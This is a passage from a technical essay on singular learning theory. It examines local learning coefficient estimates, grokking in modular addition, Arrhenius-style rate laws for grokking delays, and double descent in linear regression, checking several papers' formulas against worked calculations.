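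The bound is also very loose. With λ = 10, K = B = 1 and 1,000 samples, the middle term is 13.6, although the loss can't exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only after about 184,000 samples. For a Bayesian learner, λ/n would be 0.01 at 1,000 samples.

The proof also relies on λ less than the result suggests. Muta and Imaizumi first derive the covering bound using the Hessian rank, then replace the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. At one solution in their linear-network example, the rank is 12 and 2λ is 14, so the rank gives the tighter bound. They have shown that a solution with a low LLC is simple in a sense that matters outside Bayesian inference, but not that λ predicts generalization better than the rank does, or that training is biased toward solutions with low λ.

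### Is there ever enough data?

Dmitry Vaintrob's more basic objection, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, is that λ doesn't govern generalization in practice because real networks have far too little data. Vaintrob still accepts Watanabe's theorem and considers the LLC estimator useful.

Vaintrob's example is a network with one input, one output and 128 hidden units,

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

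which has to learn to output zero. If every a is zero, the b's can take any value, and Vaintrob concluded that λ was 64, half of the 128 constrained weights.

Any function this network computes is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wiggly curves, and the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh, the coefficients of the wigglier curves are extremely small. Most of them contribute far less than 1/n to the loss, which is too little to detect from n samples, so only a few curves matter at realistic sample sizes. Vaintrob predicted that the estimated LLC would grow like (log n)² and approach 64 only at astronomically large n. In a sampling experiment, the estimate grew as predicted.

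However, λ isn't 64. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the exact formula for one input and one output:

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2),

where H is the number of hidden units and k is √H rounded down. For H = 128 this gives 5.65. A value of 64 would be correct if the b's were frozen at random values and training changed only the a's. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) arrives by another route at an upper bound that agrees with the exact value for tanh. Vaintrob has accepted the correction but maintains that the basic problem remains.

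A rough calculation shows how much the correction matters. For weights b of size up to 1, the squared coefficient of the k-th Hermite polynomial falls roughly as exp(−π√k). Only odd polynomials contribute, and each adds at most ½ to the estimated LLC, so the estimate can't be much above (log n)²/(4π²). This approximate upper bound reaches 64 at about 7 × 10²¹ samples, but it reaches 5.65 at only about 3 million. This network may therefore need only an ordinary amount of data, although the estimate could approach its limit more slowly than the bound reaches it.

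The objection is stronger for wider networks. With 10,000 hidden units, λ is 50, and the ceiling doesn't reach 50 until about 2 × 10¹⁹ samples. The conclusion also depends on the activation function. If we replace tanh with a linear function, the loss depends only on the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, and λ is 1/2 at any width.

Watanabe draws nearly the opposite lesson from the problem of learning zero. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, λ is 500,000 if the hidden weights are frozen and at most 13,737 if training can change them. Singularities therefore reduce a Bayesian learner's error by a factor of at least 36, even though the learner has more weights to learn. This is a good argument that singularities still matter in wide networks, but it doesn't answer Vaintrob, because Watanabe assumes that n is much larger than the number of hidden units and drops terms that become negligible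 only as n grows. In the AXRP interview, Murfet had already acknowledged that unknown lower-order terms could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems.

Vaintrob gives a second reason for doubt in an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The theorem separates modes that are exactly zero from modes that are clearly nonzero, but the singular values of real weight matrices often shrink gradually, roughly like i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th. With an exponent of −0.4, the tenth is 0.398 and the eleventh is 0.383, so there is no obvious place to divide them.

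The training equations have a similar problem with such a spectrum. If all the modes start at one millionth, the eleventh takes only about 4% longer than the tenth to become half learned. Each mode takes about a third of its own half-learning time to go from 10% to 90% learned, so many modes overlap and the loss declines smoothly. This may be one reason staircases are so much clearer in toy models than in language models, and it affects both explanations of the stages equally.

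Vaintrob recommends treating LLC estimates as measurements of the volume of good solutions at a particular scale, not as approximations to λ. The transformer results from the previous section support this reading. The language model's estimated LLC rose by about 49 over its first two stages. Since Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7, the gap between the average loss during the random walk and the loss of the trained network must have grown by 49/21.7, or about 2.3. The loss fell by only 0.18 during stage LM3, when the induction circuit began to form. The random walk therefore covered differences in loss more than ten times as large as the improvement in that stage, while λ describes the limit in which those differences go to zero.

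## Grokking in modular addition

A network can fit part of an addition table either by memorising the sums or by learning to add. In the March 2026 version of *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen and colleagues follow a network as it moves from memorising to adding, and argue that the adding solution has the lower LLC.

Their network has two layers. Each of the K hidden neurons has one weight for every possible first number a and one for every possible second number b. The neuron adds the two weights that apply and squares the result. The second layer combines the squares into p scores, one for each possible answer c:

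score of c = Σⱼ v_cj (uⱼ(a) + u′ⱼ(b))².

Squaring lets the network multiply, because (x + y)² contains the product 2xy. The cosine of a sum of two angles is cos A cos B − sin A sin B, so neurons whose weights follow cosine and sine waves can use these products to add numbers as rotations around a clock. With enough neurons, though, the second layer can come close to fitting the training sums without these waves, even if the first layer still has its random starting weights.

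### The LLC during grokking

In the main experiment, p is 53 and the network has 1,024 hidden neurons. Cullen and colleagues trained it on about 1,123 of the 2,809 possible sums (40%) and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. Accuracy on the remaining sums stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. The estimated LLC peaked before this rise and fell during it, although the estimate used only training data. The researchers saw similar curves with other primes, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

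The Hessian trace, which measures total curvature, followed nearly the same path as the LLC until the end of grokking. After that, the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while the loss became steeper in the directions that remained.

The estimator's settings help explain both the agreement and the later split. They used a factor nβ of 30 and a penalty of strength 5 to keep the random walk near the trained weights. If the loss rises as ½hx² in some direction, and the sampler works perfectly, that direction adds

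½ × 30h / (30h + 5)

to the estimate. A very steep direction adds nearly ½, as it should. A direction with h = 0.01 adds only 0.028, or roughly 3h, so the shallow directions together add about three times their total curvature. The estimate therefore resembles a Hessian trace in which no direction can count for more than ½. If a few directions become steeper while many others flatten, the trace can rise while the estimate falls. Before that split, the older and simpler measure would have tracked grokking about as well.

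The penalty also affects the size of the estimate. When Cullen and colleagues changed the sampler's settings, the estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the settings fixed and compared estimates only with each other.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, had already made similar measurements at a hackathon. In networks that had learned to add, the estimated LLC was about 8p. They calculated that the simplest such network would have an LLC of 4p, and suggested that theirs may have been using at least two addition circuits. They also trained the same kind of network on tables of random answers, which it could only memorise. For tables up to p = 25, the estimate matched the number of memorised examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant. At p = 25 this is about 500, compared with about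 200 for a network that adds. The match got worse for larger tables, perhaps because the networks were too small to memorise them fully.

These results are better evidence than a plot of a single training run, because the theory predicted the two growth rates and the estimates could have contradicted it. The estimates were also stable. At p = 53, the networks' LLCs differed by only about 10%, even though the networks learned between four and seven circuits.

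However, a network trained on random answers is not an early stage of a network that later groks. Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training and reported that it followed the test loss. A reader objected that the LLC curve did not show where generalization began, and that the falling training loss could explain why the LLC rose. The networks generalized quite early in training, which makes it harder to separate the effects of generalization and falling training loss on the LLC.

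### Checking the formulas

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ. In each case they count the independent directions in which the loss rises and divide by two. For the memorising solution, they freeze the first layer at its random starting weights and count only directions in the second layer. This gives at most

λ = ½pK,

and the maximum applies here, because the 1,024 neurons almost surely compute independent functions. For the generalising solution they count both layers, and a generic solution has

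λ = ½K(3p − 1).

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorising solution has λ = 27,136 and the generalising solution has λ = 80,896. At face value, this contradicts the account, which depends on the generalising solution having the lower λ.

But the two figures cover different sets of weights. The network has 162,816 weights, of which 54,272 are in the second layer. The memorising figure is half the number of second-layer weights. The generalising figure is half the total number of weights, after subtracting one from that total for each neuron because rescaling a neuron's weights can leave its output unchanged. Most of the gap therefore comes from freezing the first layer in one case and not in the other. If the first layer could also change, the same counting rule could raise the memorising figure but not lower it.

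Freezing the first layer also leaves the second layer with only 1,024 fixed features, which is too few to fit 1,123 unrelated examples exactly, so roughly 9% of the squared error would remain. A real network can change its first layer to remove that error, so it probably reaches a different solution.

The generalising figure is too high for a different reason. The loss depends only on 148,877 numbers, the 53 scores for each of the 2,809 possible sums. There can't be more independent directions than that, so half the number of directions is at most about 74,438. The training loss depends on only 59,519 scores, which lowers the maximum to about 29,760. A memorising network with both layers free could reach the same maximum.

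| Case (p = 53, K = 1,024) | λ by counting directions |
|---|---|
| Memorising, first layer frozen | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic formula | 80,896 |
| Either solution, maximum for the loss on all sums | 74,438 |
| Either solution, maximum for the training loss | 29,760 |
| Generalising, only 343 distinct neurons | 27,097 |

The last row uses Cullen and colleagues' own correction to the formula. A trained network may not be generic, and if some neurons are zero or duplicate others, K becomes the number of distinct active neurons. The generalising solution then has the lower λ if no more than 343 neurons, about a third of the total, are distinct and active. The corrected value of λ is still only a lower bound, because λ is at least half the Hessian rank (Muta and Imaizumi's bound) and the spare neurons may add to it.

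Nobody has reported how many distinct neurons these networks use, but Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the width, even though networks of every width generalised. They conclude that the wide networks are not just small networks with redundant neurons added. The correction could still work if fewer than a third of the neurons were distinct at every width, but that would itself need explaining. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's experiments with a different architecture, the LLC grew more slowly than the network.

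We can't tell from the measured LLCs which figure is right. For an estimate of 80,896 with nβ = 30, the random walk's average loss would have to be about 2,700 above the trained network's, but a network that gave every answer a score of zero would have a loss of at most 1. Cullen and colleagues therefore test only how the LLC scales, and confirm that it grows linearly with p and with K. They would have found the same if the generalising formula were wrong by a factor of three, and the memorising figure and the number of second-layer weights are also linear in both p and K.

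I therefore don't think the formulas refute the claimed order, but they don't support it either. The evidence for that order is the measured fall in the LLC, together with Panickssery and Vaintrob's comparison between addition and random tables.

It is also unclear whether the geometry favors adding by rotation in particular. Levine lists this as an open problem for the same network trained on the full table. The question is whether, near a solution built from single-frequency waves, every exact solution with the lowest LLC must also consist of such waves. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine neurons.

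### A preference without a delay

Suppose that the claimed order is right, and that a memorising phase M and a generalising phase G have the same training loss. The log-odds from the earlier two-phase example then reduce to

log [P(G)/P(M)] = (λ_M − λ_G) log n + lower-order terms.

The leading term is positive for every n above 1. With a gap of 100 in λ and 1,123 examples, it is about 702, giving odds of about 10³⁰⁵ to 1 in favour of the generalising phase. Unless the lower-order terms are very large, a Bayesian learner would therefore never go through a memorising phase. The formula shows which phase is preferred but not how long training takes to reach it, which is why Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the optimiser.

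They do offer some indirect evidence about the delay. They score the severity of grokking by averaging the gap between training and test accuracy over a run. Higher learning rates gave lower scores and lower LLC peaks, which they interpret as a sign that training avoided the more complex regions. A simpler explanation for the scores is that a higher learning rate moves the weights further in each step, so a network could follow the same path and finish sooner. The score is also zero for any run that never reaches 95% test accuracy, so a run that fails completely gets the same score as one that succeeds immediately.

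The learning rate can have the opposite effect. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studied modular addition with different amounts of training data. The networks memorised when they had too little data and generalised above a critical amount. Near that amount, both memorising and generalising solutions can be stable, and networks trained with a low learning rate were more likely to generalise.

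This boundary should interest singular learning theorists because it is a transition in n, the number of examples, which is the variable in Watanabe's theorem. But the equation above doesn't predict it, because with fixed values of λ the equation favors generalization at every n. For the boundary to appear, the λ of the memorizing solution would have to grow with n. Panickssery and Vaintrob's measurements suggest that it might, since the estimated λ rose by about 1 for each memorized example, but was about 8p in total for the solution that performs modular addition.

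On those figures, memorising has a lower λ than generalising up to 8p examples. For p = 53 this is 424 examples, or 15% of the table. The share of the table needed to favour generalising would be 8/p, so it should halve when p doubles. This is a rough extrapolation, because the experiments varied the size of the table and always trained on 80% of it. It also departs from the standard theory, where λ depends on the true distribution and not on the sample. Still, the prediction is falsifiable, and testing it would take little compute.

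### Opposite directions

Most of the learning stages in the earlier sections looked like Type A transitions, in which the loss falls and the LLC rises. Grokking looks like a Type B transition, in which the LLC falls while the training loss stays nearly flat.

One reading is that learning follows a single law, minimising nL + λ log n, with two regimes. The learner should increase its complexity, λ, as long as this greatly reduces the loss, L. Once the loss is near zero, the learner can lower the total only by reducing λ. The LLC first rises and then falls in the grokking experiment, so a single run seems to show both regimes.

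The other reading is that the formula can fit either direction, and that researchers pick the regime after seeing the curve. Other formulas can do this too. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result and used the file size as a measure of complexity. This measure also rose as networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Their argument relies on the minimum description length principle rather than singular geometry. The principle says that the best model gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

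The second reading seems closer to the truth to me, as long as we know only which way the LLC moved. Its rise and fall support the broad idea that memorising takes more complexity than adding, but several theories share that idea.

If we ignore lower-order terms, the formula still implies that the LLC can't rise while the training loss stays flat. With 1,123 examples, each increase of 1 in λ requires the loss to fall by at least log n / n, or about 0.006, if we treat the squared error as a negative log-probability. This applies to the first half of the grokking curve, where the LLC was rising toward its peak after the network had fit nearly all the training sums. The loss might still have been falling quickly enough to satisfy this requirement, but checking would require LLC estimates on an absolute scale, which the sampler does not provide.

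The formula also rules out a grokked network returning to a memorising solution with the same training loss and a higher λ, if the dataset stays the same. Vikrant Varma and colleagues found that a grokked network can lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a small enough part of the data, which they call ungrokking. The formula would rule this out too if the values of λ were fixed, but it allows ungrokking if the memorising solution's λ is lower when there are fewer examples to memorise, as in the 8p estimate.

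### Explanations of grokking alone

Varma and colleagues explain grokking in terms of circuit efficiency. According to DeMoss and colleagues, Varma's group measures efficiency by comparing the size of a network's output scores with the size of its weights. Weight decay favours whichever circuit produces large scores from small weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but a circuit that adds does not, so adding is more efficient above a critical amount of data.

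This explanation has much the same structure as the one based on the LLC, with weight size in place of λ. In its favor, it predicted ungrokking and partial generalization near the critical amount of data. But it does not predict how long the delay lasts, because it assumes that the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues instead describe grokking as a change from lazy training, in which the network fits the data while its hidden features barely change, to rich training, in which it learns new features. They identify conditions under which generalization comes late. Cullen and colleagues use the lazy phase as their model of memorization. The explanation of why the rich phase comes later does not use the free-energy formula.

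The weight-norm account makes a more definite prediction about the delay, which is that halving the weight decay should roughly double it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier et al., 2025) attributes the late improvement to weight decay slowly shrinking the weights. Once the network fits the data, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, and weight decay moves the network along the set of solutions toward smaller weights, at a speed roughly proportional to the strength of the decay.

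Weight decay could also cause the fall in the LLC. *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that generalization coincides with the network finding a low-rank solution, and that weight decay is crucial to the trend toward lower rank. A network with low-rank weights uses fewer independent directions, so we would expect a lower LLC whether or not the LLC influenced the training. Cullen and colleagues used weight decay in their main experiment, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

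Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, however. Networks without regularisation never generalised in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) derives grokking without weight decay in a simpler model. Each input contains one useful feature, which always matches the label but has a small size ε, and d random features that are unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the useful feature by two weights, u and v, and adds a weighted sum of the random features.

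With 400 examples and 360 random features, the random features alone are enough to classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly. They are useless on new data. The model fits them quickly, and then the contribution of the useful feature, θ = εuv, grows approximately as

dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n) θ(1 − θ).

To reach 95% test accuracy, θ has to grow to about 0.83. If ε = 0.01 and θ starts at 0.001, this takes about 4,200 units of time. A useful feature ten times as large would cut this to about 420. The predicted times agreed with Gning and Dohmatob's simulations. The model still grokked with some weight decay, but too much prevented it from reaching the target.

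This is the same kind of equation that governs a single mode in a deep linear network. During the delay, the model is near a saddle, and the training loss still has to fall from about 0.05 to zero. Training accuracy doesn't show this because nearly all the examples are already classified correctly. In this model, grokking is therefore the last in a series of drops in training loss, not a move between two equally good solutions. Grokking and stagewise learning would then share a mechanism, but it comes from the training equations and doesn't involve λ. Modular addition may work differently, since a large enough network can memorise its training sums exactly.

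A delay is possible even when λ never changes. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solve a model that separates two groups of points on a line by adjusting a single threshold. The groups lie on either side of a gap centered on zero. Training accuracy is perfect once the threshold passes the nearest training point, and test accuracy is perfect once it enters the gap. Without regularization, the time between the two is

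log [(g + x − m)/(g − m)],

where g is half the width of the gap, x is the distance from the gap to the nearest training point, and m is the threshold's final position. For g = 0.1, x = 0.05 and m = 0.09, the delay is 1.8 units of time, and it rises to 3.9 if m = 0.099. Žunkovič and Ilievski also calculate the distribution of delays over random training sets.

The model has one parameter and a quadratic loss, so it is regular and λ is ½ throughout. It only weakly resembles grokking in modular addition, since in this example the test error is 2.4% when training accuracy reaches 100%. But it shows that a delay between training and test accuracy is not in itself evidence of a change in degeneracy.

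The weight-norm account also has a kind of experimental support that the LLC lacks. Ziming Liu and colleagues induced or suppressed grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules by controlling the size of the weights. An equivalent test of singular learning theory would compare networks with equally large weights and equally good fits but different LLCs, and check whether the more degenerate ones generalise sooner.

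## One rate law tried on grokking and on the toy model

Cullen and colleagues leave the length of the grokking delay to the optimiser. Lakkapragada tried to predict it from free energy, and then tried the same law on the toy model of superposition. The law comes from chemistry. In 1889 Svante Arrhenius proposed that molecules react only after getting over an energy barrier, which makes the average wait exponential in the barrier's height:

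time ∝ exp(barrier / temperature).

In a neural network, the noise of stochastic gradient descent would play the role of heat. Lakkapragada replaced the barrier with ΔF, the change in free energy from before the transition to after it:

time ∝ exp(β ΔF),

where β depends on settings such as the learning rate and the batch size.

### Two experiments

For grokking, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 53. The waiting time was the number of steps between a network memorising its training sums and getting every test sum right. For the 168 networks that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the transition, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the waiting time. The fitted line had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis, but its R² was low, meaning that it accounted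 for little of the variation.

The low R² is only weak evidence against the rate law. Escapes over a barrier are random, much like radioactive decays, so even identical networks would have waiting times that typically differ by a factor of three or four. If the law were exactly right and the average waits it predicted typically varied by a factor of two between networks, R² would still be only about 0.23.

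Leaving out the 332 networks that didn't grok is more of a problem. Some might have grokked with more training, so excluding them removes the longest waits, which tends to flatten the slope. Researchers could keep these runs in the analysis by using the methods medical statisticians apply to patients who are still alive when a study ends.

In the second experiment, Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models for 4,500 steps each. A single run could now contain several transitions. To find them, Lakkapragada smoothed the loss over about 10 steps and looked for stretches where it fell by at least 10% of its total fall during training. This time the slope was positive. A cruder method without smoothing gave a negative slope, and Lakkapragada called the test inconclusive.

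The choice of threshold can matter as much as the smoothing. In the longest sequence that Chen and colleagues observed, the final step, from one kind of pentagon to the other, accounted for only about 8% of the fall in loss, so a 10% threshold would miss it.

The waiting times in the toy model also fell into three clusters. Lakkapragada suspects that the detection rule produced the clusters, or that such a small network has nearly fixed transition times. Nearly fixed times would be a reason to doubt the rate law, because random escapes over a barrier should produce a broad spread of waiting times.

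### The sign of the slope

The latest version of the paper defines ΔF as the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, but also states that ΔF is negative. This would mean that free energy rises when a network groks, but the text describes it as falling. If β is positive, the printed formula also predicts a positive slope, whereas Lakkapragada counts a negative slope as support.

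The simplest fix is to reverse the definition of ΔF to after minus before. A drop of 100 is then −100, and a negative slope means that networks with larger drops took longer, as the text says they should. If the plot follows the printed definition, the same slope means that larger drops happened sooner, and the grokking result contradicts the hypothesis.

It would be a little surprising if larger drops did take longer. In families of similar chemical reactions, those that release more energy tend to have lower barriers and so go faster, a regularity known as the Bell–Evans–Polanyi principle.

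### Barriers and endpoints

A more basic difficulty is that the Arrhenius law doesn't include the difference in free energy between the endpoints. That difference determines only how long the forward transition takes relative to the reverse one. At room temperature and pressure, diamond has a higher free energy than graphite, but it doesn't turn into graphite on any human timescale because the barrier between them is so high. Lakkapragada acknowledges the gap and lists a principled way to estimate barriers as future work.

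*How to explain grokking* (2024) had already included the barrier, using a related formula by the chemist Henry Eyring in which the wait depends on the free energy of the transition state minus that of the initial state. With more training examples, fewer parameter settings fit them all by memorising. This raises the free energy of the initial state, lowers the barrier and shortens the delay. The argument is qualitative and doesn't include λ.

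Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, proved in November 2026 how λ enters the waiting time. They consider two separate sets of perfect solutions, with a barrier of height h between them, and gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. If the temperature ε is low enough,

log(mean waiting time) ≈ h/ε + (d/2 − λ) log(1/ε) + smaller terms,

where d is the number of parameters and λ is the learning coefficient of the starting set. The destination's λ doesn't appear. A lower λ means that the starting set has more volume around it, so the network spends longer wandering there before it finds the way out.

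Suppose that ε = 0.01, the memorising set has λ = 10 and the generalising set has λ = 8. Ignoring the constants, a return to memorising would take about 10,000 times as long as the original move to generalising. The barrier height h cancels out of this ratio, but raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 would make both waits about 150 times longer.

This gives a different prediction for Lakkapragada's data. If all the networks had the same barrier, a higher free energy before grokking should go with a shorter wait, and the free energy afterwards should not affect the wait. Lakkapragada has the estimates needed to check this, but nobody knows whether the barriers were the same.

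The formula also suggests how the delay should depend on the amount of data. *Generalization in Learning* (2026) describes early grokking experiments in which the logarithm of the training time fell roughly linearly as the training set grew. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks, λ rose by about 1 for each memorised example. If the barrier and temperature stay fixed, each extra example should then shorten the wait by a factor of 1/ε, which also gives a straight line. But the predicted line is far too steep. At ε = 0.01, ten more examples would shorten the wait by a factor of 10²⁰, whereas the delays in the early experiments were only around a million steps. Either the barrier rises as examples are added, or real training is too noisy for a formula that holds only at very low temperatures.

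Wang and Zhu are cautious about applying their theorem to grokking, because someone would first have to show that the two sets of solutions differ in test performance, that a barrier separates them, and that the easiest route crosses it at a single ordinary saddle. The theorem also assumes that noise is the same everywhere, but in real training it varies from place to place.

### Is there a barrier at all?

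Researchers disagree about whether grokking involves a barrier. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes it as an escape from a metastable regime, where the network stays for a long time but not permanently. But *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) discusses earlier work that found no large-scale barrier, either in the loss or in the number of available solutions. On that view, the network moves toward generalisation slowly, like a glass settling, because the gradients become weak once the training loss is low.

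Changing the learning rate can help tell these explanations apart. If weight decay is slowly shrinking the weights, halving the learning rate should roughly double the number of steps. Larsson's drift along a valley of perfect solutions should take four times as many. If the network has to cross a barrier, halving the learning rate halves the temperature and so doubles the exponent in the waiting time. A barrier that made the wait e⁵ times longer now makes it e¹⁰ times longer. Each step also covers half as much time, so the number of steps rises almost 300-fold.

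*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) includes such a test for addition modulo 97. Roughly halving the learning rate four times in a row multiplied the grokking time by 2.10, 3.00, 6.76 and 2.81. If a barrier caused most of the delay, these factors should have kept growing. They look more like the result of slow drift, but none of the simple rules fits them well, and there were only five seeds per learning rate.

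The toy model probably has a different kind of delay, because most of its plateaus seem to lie near saddles, which the network can leave by moving downhill. As the noise shrinks, the time to leave a saddle grows only like log(1/ε), so going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.0001 roughly doubles it. Under an Arrhenius law with a barrier of 0.1, the same change would raise the exponent from 10 to 1,000. An Arrhenius law could therefore hold for grokking but fail for the toy model's usual transitions.

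### A later test with a built-in barrier

The closest later study is Ersoy and Wiesner's *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They used a linear network with three layers of weights and a task with two features. In such a network, weight decay creates a barrier between ignoring a feature and learning it. They trained the network with enough weight decay to erase the weaker feature, then reduced the weight decay to 0.32 and kept training. Networks with fresh random weights learned both features in about 10 passes through the data, but those that had lost the weaker feature needed about 5,500.

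They then measured the escape time at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was almost linear in the batch size divided by the learning rate, as the Arrhenius law predicts, with an R² of 0.991. This R² isn't comparable to Lakkapragada's, because averaging 50 runs removes most of the randomness of individual escapes.

The estimate of the barrier's height is less convincing. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculate only 0.003 from the loss. They attribute the difference to the network's many other directions, which can make the way out harder to find. In the formula they cite, though, those directions multiply the escape time by a factor that doesn't depend on temperature, which would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

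The calculated barrier height also seems to be wrong. Solving the paper's equation for the weaker feature puts the top of the barrier at a feature strength of about 0.09, not 0.41, and gives a height of about 0.028. The fitted height is then about five times the calculated one, not fifty. By the same equation, total loss is about 0.020 higher after the escape than before, so the trapped state should have been the preferred one. The training code may scale the weight-decay penalty differently from the equation. The experiment supports an exponential dependence on the learning rate, but it doesn't show that the loss barrier explains it.

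The setup also differs from ordinary grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner put the network in the trap themselves, and a linear network can't memorise their noisy data. A gap between training and test error appeared only in a separate experiment with 25 training examples. They suggest testing whether standard grokking tasks show the same dependence on batch size and learning rate.

### What a decisive test would measure

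Lakkapragada's study comes closer than any other to a carry-over test, because it applies one equation with the same free energy to grokking and to learning in stages. But it fits a separate line to each, so even matching slopes would have shown only that the same kind of equation fits both. The constants couldn't have been compared, because the LLC sampler used a penalty of 5 for the addition networks and 1 for the toy models, with different step sizes, and the scale of the estimates depends on these settings.

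The mixed result doesn't count against unification either. Singular learning theory doesn't imply that waiting times depend on the difference between endpoints, so the theory could be correct even if this law clearly failed.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that, over a middle range of weight sizes, the grokking delay grows exponentially with the size of the weights relative to a critical value for each task. The same exponent, about 7.5, works for primes that differ by a factor of up to 1.7. Holding the weights larger by a tenth of the critical value should therefore roughly double the delay for any of these primes. Nobody seems to have shown that a constant from one of the three phenomena also works for another, with this law or with any based on free energy.

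To test one rate law on both systems, researchers would first need to measure barriers. They could search for the path between two solutions whose highest loss is as low as possible. In the toy model, a good candidate is the move from the 5⁺-gon, where training gets stuck, to the hexagon. For modular addition, the search would run from a memorising network to a generalising one. If it kept finding paths with almost no barrier, the Arrhenius law wouldn't apply to grokking.

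Researchers would also need to measure the temperature independently, because anyone free to adjust both the barrier and the temperature can fit a very wide range of learning speeds. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses an Arrhenius analogy for transformers in which the barrier rises with task difficulty and the temperature rises with the share of data used in training. If researchers add the noise themselves, they know the temperature and the formula has no free constant. With ordinary batch noise, they could fit one constant relating the learning rate and batch size to the temperature in the toy model, then use it unchanged to predict the delay in modular addition.

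The rule for detecting a transition has to stay fixed too. In their main experiments, Ersoy and Wiesner count an escape when the test error falls below the midpoint between the plateau and the best solution. Any such rule would work if researchers chose it before seeing the waiting times, applied it to both systems, and included unfinished runs.

Success would support the general theory of barrier crossing, which chemists have used for over a century without learning coefficients. Singular learning theory adds the term with λ. To test that term, researchers would compare starting solutions with equal barriers but different values of λ, and check whether the logarithm of the wait falls by log(1/ε) for each unit of λ. At ε = 0.01, one unit should change the wait a hundredfold, which would be large enough to detect even with noisy estimates.

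## Double descent in samples and in model size

Sample-wise double descent and Watanabe's theorems share a variable, the number of samples, so we can compare them directly. In linear regression, we can calculate the whole double descent curve by hand.

### Why the error peaks

In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) analysed the same kind of model as the hundred-coefficient example. We change only the noise variance in that example, from 0.04 to 0.25. With fewer than 100 training examples, the learner again picks the shortest coefficient vector that fits them, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero.

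The error has two sources. The first is that the inputs of n examples span only n of the 100 directions in coefficient space, so the learner gets no information about the others. On average it misses a fraction 1 − n/100 of the signal, so this part of the error always shrinks as n grows.

The other source is the noise in the labels, which the learner has to fit exactly. A new example can only change the coefficients along the part of its input that lies outside the span of the earlier inputs, because any other change would spoil the earlier fits. The squared length of that part averages 100 − n. When it is short, the coefficients have to move a long way to absorb a small error in the label. If Tₙ is the average squared displacement that the noise causes, per unit of noise variance, then

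Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + (1 + Tₙ)/(d − n − 2),

where d is the number of inputs. The 1 comes from the noise in the new label, and the Tₙ in the numerator comes from the bad prediction that the earlier noise produces for it. Starting from T₀ = 0, this gives Tₙ = n/(d − n − 1). The expected error on new inputs, excluding the noise itself, is therefore

(1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n − 1) for n below d − 1,

where σ² is the noise variance. Nakkiran gives the approximate version for large d. Above 100 examples the learner can no longer fit every label, the noise starts to average out, and the error is σ² d/(n − d − 1).

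| Examples n | Missing signal | Fitted noise | Total error | Total with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

To the left of the peak, the error is lowest at about 49 examples. The 51st example reduces the missing signal by 0.010 and adds 0.0105 of fitted noise, so adding data has just begun to increase the error. The 91st example also reduces the missing signal by 0.010 but adds 0.34 of fitted noise.

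The expected error is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 examples because rare datasets produce enormous errors, though the error for any single dataset is finite. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error and compares confidence intervals at different sample sizes to check that the rise isn't just chance variation between datasets.

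### A penalty that removes it

The last column of the table comes from ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error on the training data. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that in this setting the best multiple is dσ² divided by the sum of the squared true coefficients. Here that sum is 1, so the best multiple is 25, whatever the number of examples. With this multiple, or any larger one, adding a training example never raises the expected error. To a close approximation, the error e at the best multiple solves 100e² + (n − 75)e − 25 = 0, which gives the figures in that column.

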